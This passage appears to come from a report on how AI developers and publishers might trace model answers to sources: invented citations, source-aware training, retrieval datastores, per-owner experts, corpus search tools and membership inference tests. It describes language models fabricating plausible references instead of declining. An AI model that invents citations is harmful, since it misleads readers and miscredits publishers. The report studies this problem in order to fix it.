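A model that lacks the right source can decline to give one, or it can produce a reference that looks right. References are easy to imitate because each part is predictable from the topic. A request for a paper on bridge corrosion makes certain surnames, journals and title words likely, and the model can combine them into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Requests for references seem to trigger most of this. When Naser gave the ten models the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. An ordinary model is therefore unlikely to credit a newspaper unless the reader asks, and any credit it then gives may be a guess.

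Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 59%, about 18 of the other 30 responses would be wrong answers. In the rest, it would have declined to answer or been only partly right.

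Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates as low as 4%. The test covers facts in general, so these numbers aren't rates of invented references. Some of the most capable models still often answer when they should decline, but the lower rates show that this is not inevitable.

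A model that declines to name a source avoids crediting the wrong newspaper for the bridge story, but it also leaves the right one uncredited. In the biomedical study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

### Asking a model to check its citations

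If a model could reliably identify the references it invented, it could discard them. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed asking the model follow-up questions about each reference, such as who wrote it. Models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works but often recalled real works' authors accurately. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) says that these checks reduced by 20 to 30% the share of accepted references that were false, which is useful but leaves many false references. The checks could also reject real papers, since the biomedical study shows that models often list the wrong authors for them.

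Models have done badly when asked directly whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even with web search. The best model reached 56%, but only by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. The test was hard because the invalid references had already got past human reviewers and some were distorted versions of real ones.

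Signs of care in a model's reasoning also do little to show whether its references are real. Mobini and colleagues scored summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning for expressions of doubt and mentions of checking whether a reference existed. At a given level of reasoning effort, references were no more likely to be real when the summaries contained more of this language.

Agreement between models is a better sign that a cited work is real. Naser found that 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real. But models tend to agree on famous works that they all encountered many times, and their agreement is little evidence of which document any one model learned from.

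### Asking a model what it trained on

A publisher might also ask a chatbot whether it trained on the publisher's archive. The answer would be weak evidence because the model has no record of its training data. It predicts a reply from what it learned about the publisher, and perhaps from news about licensing deals or later training on how to answer such questions. It could answer "yes" because its training data included an article about a licensing deal, even if the developer never trained it on the archive, or "no" even though it trained on copies of the archive under other sites' names.

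Statistical tests for whether a model trained on a text have more information than a chatbot's reply, because they use the probabilities the model gives to the text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) recounts an evaluation by Duan and colleagues, which found that most such tests did barely better than chance on large language models. If the probabilities for an article's exact words rarely reveal whether a model trained on it, there is little reason to trust a one-word answer from the same model.

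Asking the chatbot to recite the article is a better test, but it isn't conclusive. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took the passages a model could reproduce out of its training data, then trained a model without them. Models could still complete some passages that were absent from the training data, at least as judged by the usual test of matching sequences of words.

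A model might have better evidence about a document in its prompt than about an article from pretraining. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how a model responds when asked whether an answer came from such a document or from what it already knew. The researchers could change the model's report by altering values it had stored while reading and answering, so even this simpler kind of report can be manipulated from inside the model. The model has no such stored values for an article from pretraining, because it processed the article long before the conversation began.

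A developer could list its licensed publishers in the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot could then repeat the list accurately. But the evidence would be the developer's list, which a publisher could ask the developer for directly.

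## Training or building a model to keep track of its sources

In ordinary pretraining, a newspaper's name rarely follows the facts it reported, so a model gets little training in naming the source. Developers can change this by writing a label into each document and training the model to give the label with its answers. They can also design a model that keeps text from different owners in separate parts. Researchers have tried both, mostly with small models. Labels can teach a model to name a supporting document, but on real text it names the wrong one more than half the time. Separate parts give firmer evidence of where an answer came from, but often narrow the source only to a large collection of text.

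### Adding labels to the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, took a finished model and trained it further in three steps:

1. They gave every document an identifier and inserted it into the text.
2. They continued pretraining on the labeled documents. The identifier was now part of the text, so the model learned to predict it like any other words.
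3. They tuned the model on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of a supporting document.

For a question $z$, an answer $r$ and an identifier $c$, the third step adjusts the weights to increase

$$\log P(r \mid z) + \log P(c \mid r, z)$$

The second term trains the model to predict the source from the fact. A developer can't write questions about every document in a corpus, so the researchers used only half the documents in this step. They tested the model on the other half, which it had seen with labels but had never been trained to cite.

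The corpus consisted of 100,000 synthetic documents, each containing facts such as "Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX" about two to four invented people. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of those people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, so every question had one correct source. The model, TinyLlama, had 1.1 billion weights.

The model cited sources much more accurately when a document's identifier was repeated after every sentence than when it appeared only at the start or end. An identifier at the start taught the model to predict the text from the identifier, but citing requires the reverse. An identifier at the end did no better, because the model learned to predict it from the whole document, while a question supplies only one fact. With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked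 the right document first for 47.3% of those, so it got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of all questions. The repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

A single label at the end could also work if the model recited the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the label. This harmed the model's general ability less, but it made answers longer. It would be hard to use for news, because models seldom memorize an article well enough to recite it, and a publisher might object if they did.

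The model needed a lot of repetition. It went through the corpus ten times and saw each document with its sentences in several orders. When Khalifa and colleagues instead repeated a fact across several documents, the model answered more questions correctly, but its citations did not improve. By analogy, forty newspapers reporting the Mill Street bridge closure would help a model learn the date without helping it credit the Chronicle.

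Since the identifiers contained parts of surnames, the model might have guessed them from the question. The researchers compared its ten best guesses for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. On a scale where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap, the average was only 0.08. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contained no clues, the model still ranked the right document first 39.8% of the time.

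### Real documents

Unlike invented biographies, which state each fact in one short, regular sentence, real documents spread facts over several paragraphs, and questions about them rarely repeat their wording. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test called CitePretrainBench from Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. The corpus had about 390 million tokens, and each document's title served as its identifier.

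Their baseline, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of a document or a long section of it. Active indexing also trains the model on new text that another language model writes from the documents. Because of the reversal curse, this text has to cover both directions:

- Forward augmentation goes from the source to its facts. For the bridge story, a generated question might be "According to 'Mill Street Bridge Closes', when did the city close the bridge?", followed by a detailed answer.
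- Backward augmentation goes from facts to sources. The generator receives related passages from two to four documents and writes a question that requires several of them. Its answer gives a title after each claim.

The table shows citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that were correct. For scientific papers and fictional documents, a citation counted as correct only if it matched the document the question was based on. For the other two groups, another model judged whether the cited document supported the claim.

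| Model and training | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no added pretraining | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, active indexing | 31.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

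GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers, compared with 66.6 for the actively indexed Qwen model, but none of GPT-4.1's citations were correct. Although the comparison is uneven because GPT-4.1 had no special training on these titles, it shows that a model can know a lot about a subject without being able to name the document a question came from. Wikipedia is an exception because its titles are easy to guess. Even the Qwen model without added pretraining got a fifth of its Wikipedia citations right.

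Larger models cited better within each family. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model beat the 7-billion-weight version on all four groups, though its precision never exceeded 41%. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the improvement continues in models with 100 billion weights or more.

Another experiment suggests why adding titles did so little. Given a complete fictional document, a passively indexed model ranked the right title first 27.0% of the time. Many more passes over the same text raised this to 74.6%, but lowered the model's score from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only a question and its own answer, so it had learned to label documents without learning to cite them for individual facts. The actively indexed model scored 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second. Paraphrasing the documents helped less than active indexing, so the practice questions contributed something beyond varied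 wording.

### The cost of active indexing

Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens to the 390-million-token corpus, about seven times the original amount. The longest training run for a 7-billion-weight model took 320 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Once trained, the model needs little computation per answer to cite from memory, whereas Huang and colleagues' comparison retrieval system needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. More generated text would probably help, since precision on the fictional documents was still rising when the added text was 16 times as long as the originals.

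Applying the same sevenfold expansion to a corpus like FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, would add more than 100 trillion tokens. A single licensed archive of a million 1,000-token articles would need only about 7 billion added tokens, or roughly 0.05% of FineWeb's size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labeling only selected, reliable sources.

The extra training can also make a model worse at other tasks. After training on the fictional documents alone, a model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. The titles don't seem to be the main reason, because training on the same documents without them lowered accuracy to 50.8%.

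Retrieval remains better when the search works well. On the fictional documents, a system with good search results answered 62.2% of questions correctly, compared with 31.9% for the actively indexed model working from memory. With poor search results, the retrieval system's accuracy fell to 19.8%. Some newer work on citation also relies on search. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to recover a missing citation in a scientific passage by searching an outside index of papers.

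### Guessing titles and choosing from a list

A title that describes its document gives the model a hint. To measure how much these hints mattered, Huang and colleagues compared each question and answer about a fictional document with all 6,822 titles and ranked the titles by similarity in meaning. The right title ranked 208th on average. In the group where titles gave the least help, the right title ranked 761st on average, but the model's citations were still correct 40.0% of the time, compared with 55.9% in the group where titles gave the most. The model therefore used the hints when they existed but had also learned which facts belonged to which document.

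Descriptive titles were also much easier to learn than codes. In a preliminary test with scientific papers, a small model ranked the right title first for 53.3% of documents after training. The figure was only 2.0% with numerical codes that grouped similar papers together.

Both studies also restricted the model's citations to titles on an approved list. While the model writes a title, the program allows only tokens that continue some title on the list. If the only approved title starting with "Mill Street" is "Mill Street Bridge Closes", the model can't write "Mill Street Bridge Collapses". The model therefore can't invent a reference, which can't be guaranteed with an ordinary chatbot. GPT-4.1 had no such restriction because its users can't impose one.

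But the restriction doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right title. Asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, one model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which fit the topic but didn't support the answer, instead of the correct document about Boston's infrastructure plans. A reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but a real title cited wrongly credits a real publisher with something it never reported. A correct citation can also accompany a wrong answer, as it did in 6.2% of examples in an analysis of the best Qwen model on the fictional documents. A reader who saw the right newspaper named might be more inclined to believe a wrong date.

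### Whether a correct citation shows the cause

Huang and colleagues argue that when a model reproduces a document's identifier, it is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it. This is reasonable for the fictional documents because no other source contained their facts. A model that gives the right answer and title almost certainly learned both from the document or from text generated from it.

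The argument is much weaker for real documents, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere. Qwen's training before the experiment very likely included much of Wikipedia, so the added training may have taught it only which title to attach to a fact it had already learned.

If a developer trains on the Chronicle's bridge story with a label, and on thirty unlabeled web pages that give the same date, the model could learn the date mainly from the web pages and the label from the Chronicle. Its citation would be correct in the sense that the Chronicle did report the closure, but the model might have given the same answer without the Chronicle's story. If the developer labeled only its licensed archives and restricted citations to their titles, any citation for a fact from an unlabeled blog would name a licensed publisher.

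The developer also chooses what each label says. If a website copied the bridge story and the developer labeled the copy with the website's name, the model would learn to credit the website. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates so that each document had one title. A developer who did the same for news would have to decide which newspaper to credit.

To test causation directly, researchers would remove the Chronicle's story and everything generated from it, retrain the model, and check whether it still gave the date. The two studies instead measured whether the citation pointed to a known or supporting document. Internal citations are therefore a form of corroborative attribution that the model produces from memory. They could satisfy a publisher who wants readers to see its name, but they can't show how much the publisher's archive contributed to an answer.

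### Keeping text outside the weights

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, avoided the problem by leaving restricted text out of training. They trained the main version of their 1.3-billion-weight model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and forum discussions. They kept other text, such as news and copyrighted books, in a datastore that the model retrieves from while it writes.

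One of their two methods is ordinary retrieval. The other works on single tokens. The system first runs the model over every stored text and saves an entry for each token. The entry consists of a list of numbers representing the words before the token, together with the token itself. While writing, the system looks for saved entries whose preceding words resemble the current ones, and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. In the standard form of this method, if entry $i$ holds token $v_i$ and lies at distance $d_i$ from the current text $x$, the probability of the next token $y$ is

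$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

where $P_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the weights and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

Suppose the model has written "The Mill Street bridge closed on May" and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The weights alone give "4" a probability of 0.05. In the datastore, entries from the Chronicle contribute 70% of the probability, all of it for "4", and the other entries contribute the rest for other days. The probability of "4" is then $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.375$, and the Chronicle supplied 0.35 of that, or 93%. This calculation isn't possible for a model that stores all its knowledge in its weights.

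However, the result applies to a word, not a claim. In one example from Min and colleagues, the model had to predict the word "Azkaban" in the sixth *Harry Potter* novel. The closest entry came from a different conversation in the fourth novel that mentioned the same prison. That passage helped predict the word, but it couldn't support the sentence's claim that prisoners had escaped. Crediting a whole sentence would mean combining the sources of all its words, including common ones like "the" that almost any document could supply.

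To remove a document, the developer simply deletes its entries, and the document can no longer affect any answer. The researchers tested this with the seven *Harry Potter* books, measuring how well the model predicted each book with and without the other six in the datastore. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, averaged 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore.

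The datastore also made the model much better at predicting news articles. Its perplexity on them fell from 23.3 to 8.0, below the 12.0 of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. Larger datastores gave better predictions but slower answers. They also need a lot of storage. With 2,048 numbers for each token, a billion tokens of text would take about 4 terabytes at 16 bits per number before compression, roughly a thousand times the size of the text itself.

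Min and colleagues suggest that owners could give separate permissions for training and for the datastore, and receive credit or payment whenever their text contributes to a prediction. Today's contracts similarly distinguish training rights from display rights. SILO can attribute a publisher's text because the developer put it in the datastore instead of training on it.

### A separate set of weights for each owner

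Another design keeps text in the weights but gives each owner a separate block of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, several blocks called experts sit side by side, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. In each layer, the output for an input $x$ is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i\, M_i(x)$$

Here $M_i$ is expert $i$, and the router's scores $r(x)$ decide which experts run and how much each one counts.

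In most such models, the developer trains all the experts together on the same mixture of text, so the experts don't correspond to sources. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that in OLMoE, an open model of this kind, a small group of experts did most of the processing for all kinds of input.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained each expert on its own dataset. They began with a 7-billion-weight model trained on public text. Each data owner would receive a copy, add one new expert, and train only that expert and its router entry on the owner's data. The rest of the model would stay fixed so that experts trained in different places could still work together. The owner would then send back the trained expert and keep the data. The researchers built a full version with seven such experts alongside the public one, and released a smaller version with six.

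This permits attribution to an owner's whole dataset. A developer could measure how much the news expert affected an answer by running the model with and without that expert, which requires no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. Within one expert, though, the updates from many documents are again mixed together, so the developer can't identify the bridge story's effect.

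The router's choices can't replace the comparison as a way to divide credit among owners. In FlexOlmo, the router tended to pick the expert that matched the subject, such as the math expert for math, but it also often picked the public expert and used different combinations in different layers. Being chosen also doesn't prove that an expert mattered. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMoE that removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a time. The loss rose by less than 0.083 on average in the early and middle layers tested, but by 0.431 in the last layer. FlexOlmo's experts may be less interchangeable because they learn from different data, but testing that would require removing them.

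Separate experts require many extra weights and a lot of training data. The seven in the full version added about 30 billion weights to the original 7 billion, more than 4 billion each, so a thousand publishers with one expert each would need over 4 trillion. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas an archive of a million 1,000-token articles contains 1 billion. Smaller publishers would probably have to pool their archives and share one expert. In the experiment, the "news" dataset stood in for closed archives and consisted of web pages that a classifier had identified as news. *FlexMoRE* (2026) tests whether much smaller experts can replace the full-size ones.

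Sending weights instead of data also reveals something about the data. In a test with 10,000 math documents, Shi and colleagues extracted 0.7% of them from the combined model and 0.1% from a model that had never seen the dataset. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router starts from the average of numerical summaries of an owner's documents, which exposes that average to anyone who receives it.

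Some designs divide the weights more finely. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that fetches small blocks of weights related to the current text, so documents on similar subjects mostly update the same blocks. Credit could go to a group of related documents, probably from several publishers. *RoDeL* (2026) writes each document into its own small set of added weights, called an adapter. A model answering from the bridge story's adapter would have an obvious source to cite. But a person or system must choose that adapter before the model can answer, so the problem of finding the right document remains. *RoDeL* uses adapters as a form of memory, and attribution would be a by-product.

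### Building predictions from prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, changed the last step of a model so that each prediction is a sum of visible parts. An ordinary model turns the text so far into a list of numbers $z$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Their model, called PRISM, first rebuilds $z$ from a few patterns learned in training, called prototypes. With $p_i$ for a prototype and $a_i$ for how strongly it applies, the scores are

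$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

The remainder $r$ is the part of $z$ that the prototypes don't explain. Training pulls each prototype toward real passages, so that a user can look up the training text closest to it.

After the words "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype supported "bit", as in "a little bit", and another supported practical words such as "help" and "work". In a larger model, one prototype covered years and another completed place names such as San Francisco. Such patterns recur across huge numbers of documents. The 1.6-billion-weight version had 16,384 prototypes and used up to 32 for each token, so each prototype could apply at an average of about 20 million positions in 10 billion training tokens. A prototype that helped predict the date of the bridge closure would probably lead to a large number of sentences containing dates, which might include one from the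 Chronicle's story.

At the largest size, PRISM's prototypes added 1.7% to the number of weights and slowed training by about 3%. Average scores on standard tests stayed within 2.5 percentage points of those of ordinary models with the same size and training. But developers would have to train new models this way from the start, because prototypes added to a finished model were much less closely tied to real training text.

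The design also speeds up the search for influential training examples. On a 124-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories, the search was about 470 times faster than with a leading method for ordinary models. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but neither is known to be correct. Ley and colleagues leave it to later work to attribute whole passages to documents and to check the scores by retraining without the supposed sources. They mention licensing and royalties as possible uses if attribution to sources succeeds.

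### What a licensor could supply

Publishers can't make any of these methods work on their own, but they can provide text that suits the methods. A good feed would separate each article's body from its title, byline and date. Each title should be unique and informative, or the developer may replace it. Huang and colleagues had a language model write new titles for documents whose titles were missing, poor or duplicated. A Chronicle article headed only "Bridge Closed" could be given a title that the Chronicle never used.

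The publisher could give each article a code that stays the same even if an editor changes the headline. Since models learn codes badly, the developer would train on the descriptive title and keep a separate table linking each title to its code and web address. Including the newspaper's name in the title would let the model credit the publisher as well as the article. A list of the sites that reprint the publisher's stories would help the developer put the same label on every copy.

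Active indexing would also need permission to generate new text from the articles. The developer has to produce questions, answers and summaries, perhaps seven times as much text as the archive contains. A contract that covers only training on the original articles might not clearly allow this.

The contract would also have to cover what happens when it ends. With SILO, the developer can delete a publisher's entries, and with FlexOlmo it can remove an expert trained only on that publisher's text. With labels, the developer can take the publisher's titles off the approved list. The model would then stop citing the Chronicle but could still give the date it learned from the Chronicle's story.

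## Checking text against the training corpus

A developer has to set up labels or separate weights before training a model. A developer that has kept its training corpus can also look for sources afterwards, by searching the corpus for the words of an answer. A publisher can't run this search because it can't see the corpus, but it can test statistically whether a model was trained on its articles.

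### Searching the corpus for an answer's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its open models. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches the full training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

No program could read that much text for every answer, so Ai2 prepares an index called a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "the bridge closed the road", the sorted list would be:

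- "bridge closed the road" (position 2)
- "closed the road" (position 3)
- "road" (position 5)
- "the bridge closed the road" (position 1)
- "the road" (position 4)

Sorting the passages puts those that begin alike next to each other. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

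The same search also finds partial matches. "The bridge collapsed" isn't in the small corpus, but it would fall between the last two entries. The passage that shares the longest beginning with it must be one of those two, and here it is the first, which also starts with "the bridge". The program therefore needs only one search for each starting point in the answer, instead of one for every possible phrase.

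OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure this, it multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest results.
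3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, using the user's prompt and the answer as the search query.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Ai2 later connected the tool to Olmo 3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

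### Why a match doesn't show the cause

Suppose a model writes: "An inspector saw daylight through the deck of the Mill Street bridge. The safety of residents is our top priority." The first sentence occurs in one training document, the Chronicle's story, and the second in thousands.

Step 2 favors the first sentence. If the words in "daylight through the deck" have corpus frequencies of 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20 and 1 in a million, their product is $5 \times 10^{-17}$. For "our top priority", frequencies of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 give $10^{-12}$, 20,000 times higher. In a long answer, OLMoTrace would probably drop the second sentence.

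For the first sentence, the tool would show the Chronicle's story, which would prove that the sentence was in the training data. A model is unlikely to produce such an unusual sentence by chance, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model learned the words from the story. To confirm this, someone would have to find out what the model would have written if it had not been trained on the story.

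If the tool kept the second sentence, it would show ten of the thousands of documents that contain it. All ten would be real matches, but the model would almost certainly have written the sentence without any of them. The tool reports both kinds of match the same way. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the output or citations for it. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

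Many matches are off topic. Liu and colleagues had another language model rate the documents, and it rated 63.3% of the top-ranked ones relevant to the conversation. The tool can also point to the wrong publisher. It shows the original address for most web documents, but if deduplication kept a blog's copy of the bridge story, that address would be the blog's.

Paraphrase causes the opposite problem. If the model writes "The city shut the crossing because light was visible through its floor", it restates the Chronicle's facts, but a search for exact wording finds only fragments such as "the city". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar failure on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Longer passages were harder because they contained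 more renamed variables, each of which interrupted the match.

Any developer with its full training data could offer such a tool. But Liu and colleagues note that it can expose copyrighted text in the corpus, which may discourage companies facing lawsuits.

### Code matching in GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, runs a similar check in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2023) introduced the check as a private test and later made it generally available. According to GitHub's *Code referencing*, the system compares suggestions and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on the site. Users receive a notice when 150 characters or more match. According to GitHub's *Find matching code*, the notice includes the matching file's address and its license, if found.

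Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. When Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, the system checks only the suggestions the programmer accepts unchanged. In February 2026, GitHub extended the check to Copilot's coding agent, which works in the background (GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*). Users can normally have Copilot block matching code, but the agent doesn't support this and instead highlights the match in its log.

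Copilot searches an index of public GitHub repositories, not its model's training data. The index can include code published after the model was trained, and it leaves out private repositories and code from other sites. A programmer can use a match to find out whose license may apply, but not whether the model trained on the code. An AI developer could build the same kind of index from the Chronicle's archive, even if the developer had never trained a model on the archive.

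### Membership inference

For some models, a publisher who can't see the corpus can still obtain the probability the model assigns to each token in a text. Membership inference uses these probabilities to estimate whether the text was in the training data.

The simplest test computes the loss $L(x;\theta)$, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, and predicts that the model trained on the text if the loss is below some threshold. But predictable text has a low loss anyway. A model might have a loss of 1.2 on a weather forecast it has never seen, and 2.1 on the bridge story even after training on it. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the loss of a second model, called a reference model:

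$$\text{score}(x) = L(x;\theta) - L(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

If the reference model has a loss of 1.2 on the forecast and 2.5 on the bridge story, the scores are 0 and −0.4, so the bridge story now looks more like training text.

Researchers usually report a test's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. On a sample of the whole training corpus, the best test had an AUC of 0.558. Most results for individual kinds of text were below 0.6, with GitHub code as the main exception.

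Duan and colleagues give two explanations. First, developers train large models on huge corpora for only about one pass, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the corpus overlap with texts inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the corpus also occurred in the training data. Changing a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text was also enough to make the tests classify it as unseen.

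Some earlier tests had appeared to work much better because researchers compared old training texts with newer texts. One test had reached an AUC of about 0.7 at separating old Wikipedia articles in the training data from articles written after training. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the training articles with old articles that the model had never trained on, and the AUC was still 0.7, which showed that the test was detecting the age of the text. A newspaper could make the same mistake if it compared its archive with stories it published after a model's training ended.

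### Stronger tests

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, asked whether the tests were too weak or the task was too hard. They used a much more expensive method called LiRA. It trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have trained on any given text $x$. It then checks which half the suspect model resembles more:

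$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\text{suspect model's loss} \mid \text{models trained with } x)}{p(\text{suspect model's loss} \mid \text{models trained without } x)}$$

A ratio above 1 suggests that the suspect model trained on $x$.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each main test. When they followed typical training practice, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the billion-weight model. Repeating the data made detection easier, and one model's AUC rose to 0.797 after ten passes.

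Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it most strongly identified as one model's training data, 287 (29%) had not been used in training, compared with about half of the whole pool. It identified the other 713 correctly, but even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of one exact copy. A model can therefore retain statistical evidence of an article that it could not realistically reproduce word for word.

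Newer studies have improved the tests but not solved the problem. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using training texts and texts outside the training data that were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68, and no test that left the model unchanged averaged more than 0.61 on pretraining text. Problems from purpose-built math datasets were much easier to detect, and the more effective tests averaged 0.86 on them. Without the matching, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

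Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, train the suspect model further before testing it. They reward it for continuing a text correctly, expecting it to improve more easily on texts it has already trained on. On Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce differences in date, the method reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.543 for the best test that left the model unchanged. A result of 0.924 on scientific papers is harder to interpret because the papers from outside the training data were newer. The method requires permission to retrain the model, which a publisher is unlikely to have for a commercial chatbot.

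Even a perfect test would leave some of a publisher's questions unanswered. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original string. If the corpus contained only a paraphrase of the bridge story, the test would correctly report that the original was not in the training data, although the model might have learned every fact in it. The test also can't show whether the developer had a license, because identical licensed and scraped copies produce the same weights.

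### Testing a whole archive

A publisher usually wants to know about thousands of articles, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose training shifts the average test score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A shift that small is almost useless for judging one article. But with 1,000 published articles and 1,000 comparable unpublished ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$ standard deviations. The shift is 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 1.3% of the time.

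Maini and colleagues call their version of this idea dataset inference. The publisher provides published texts that it suspects the developer used, and similar texts that the developer could not have seen. The tester splits both groups in two, using the first halves to find which of 52 membership scores are useful for this kind of text and the second halves for the final comparison.

They tested this method on all 20 parts of the Pile. For Pythia 12B, 1,000 texts were enough to detect training on each part, with p-values below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the texts.) They found no false positives when they compared two groups of unseen texts. A threshold of 0.1 still allows a false alarm rate of up to one in ten, which is high for an accusation of copyright infringement.

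The unseen texts are the hardest requirement for a newspaper to meet. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished drafts. But editors usually change a newspaper's drafts before publication, and rejected stories may differ from printed ones. A test could detect these differences rather than whether the model was trained on the published articles. The method also needs the model's loss, which commercial chatbots usually don't reveal, so Maini and colleagues imagine a court or other trusted party running it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the loss, but it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the texts, which could easily happen if filtering and deduplication removed much of an archive.

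### Planting a marker

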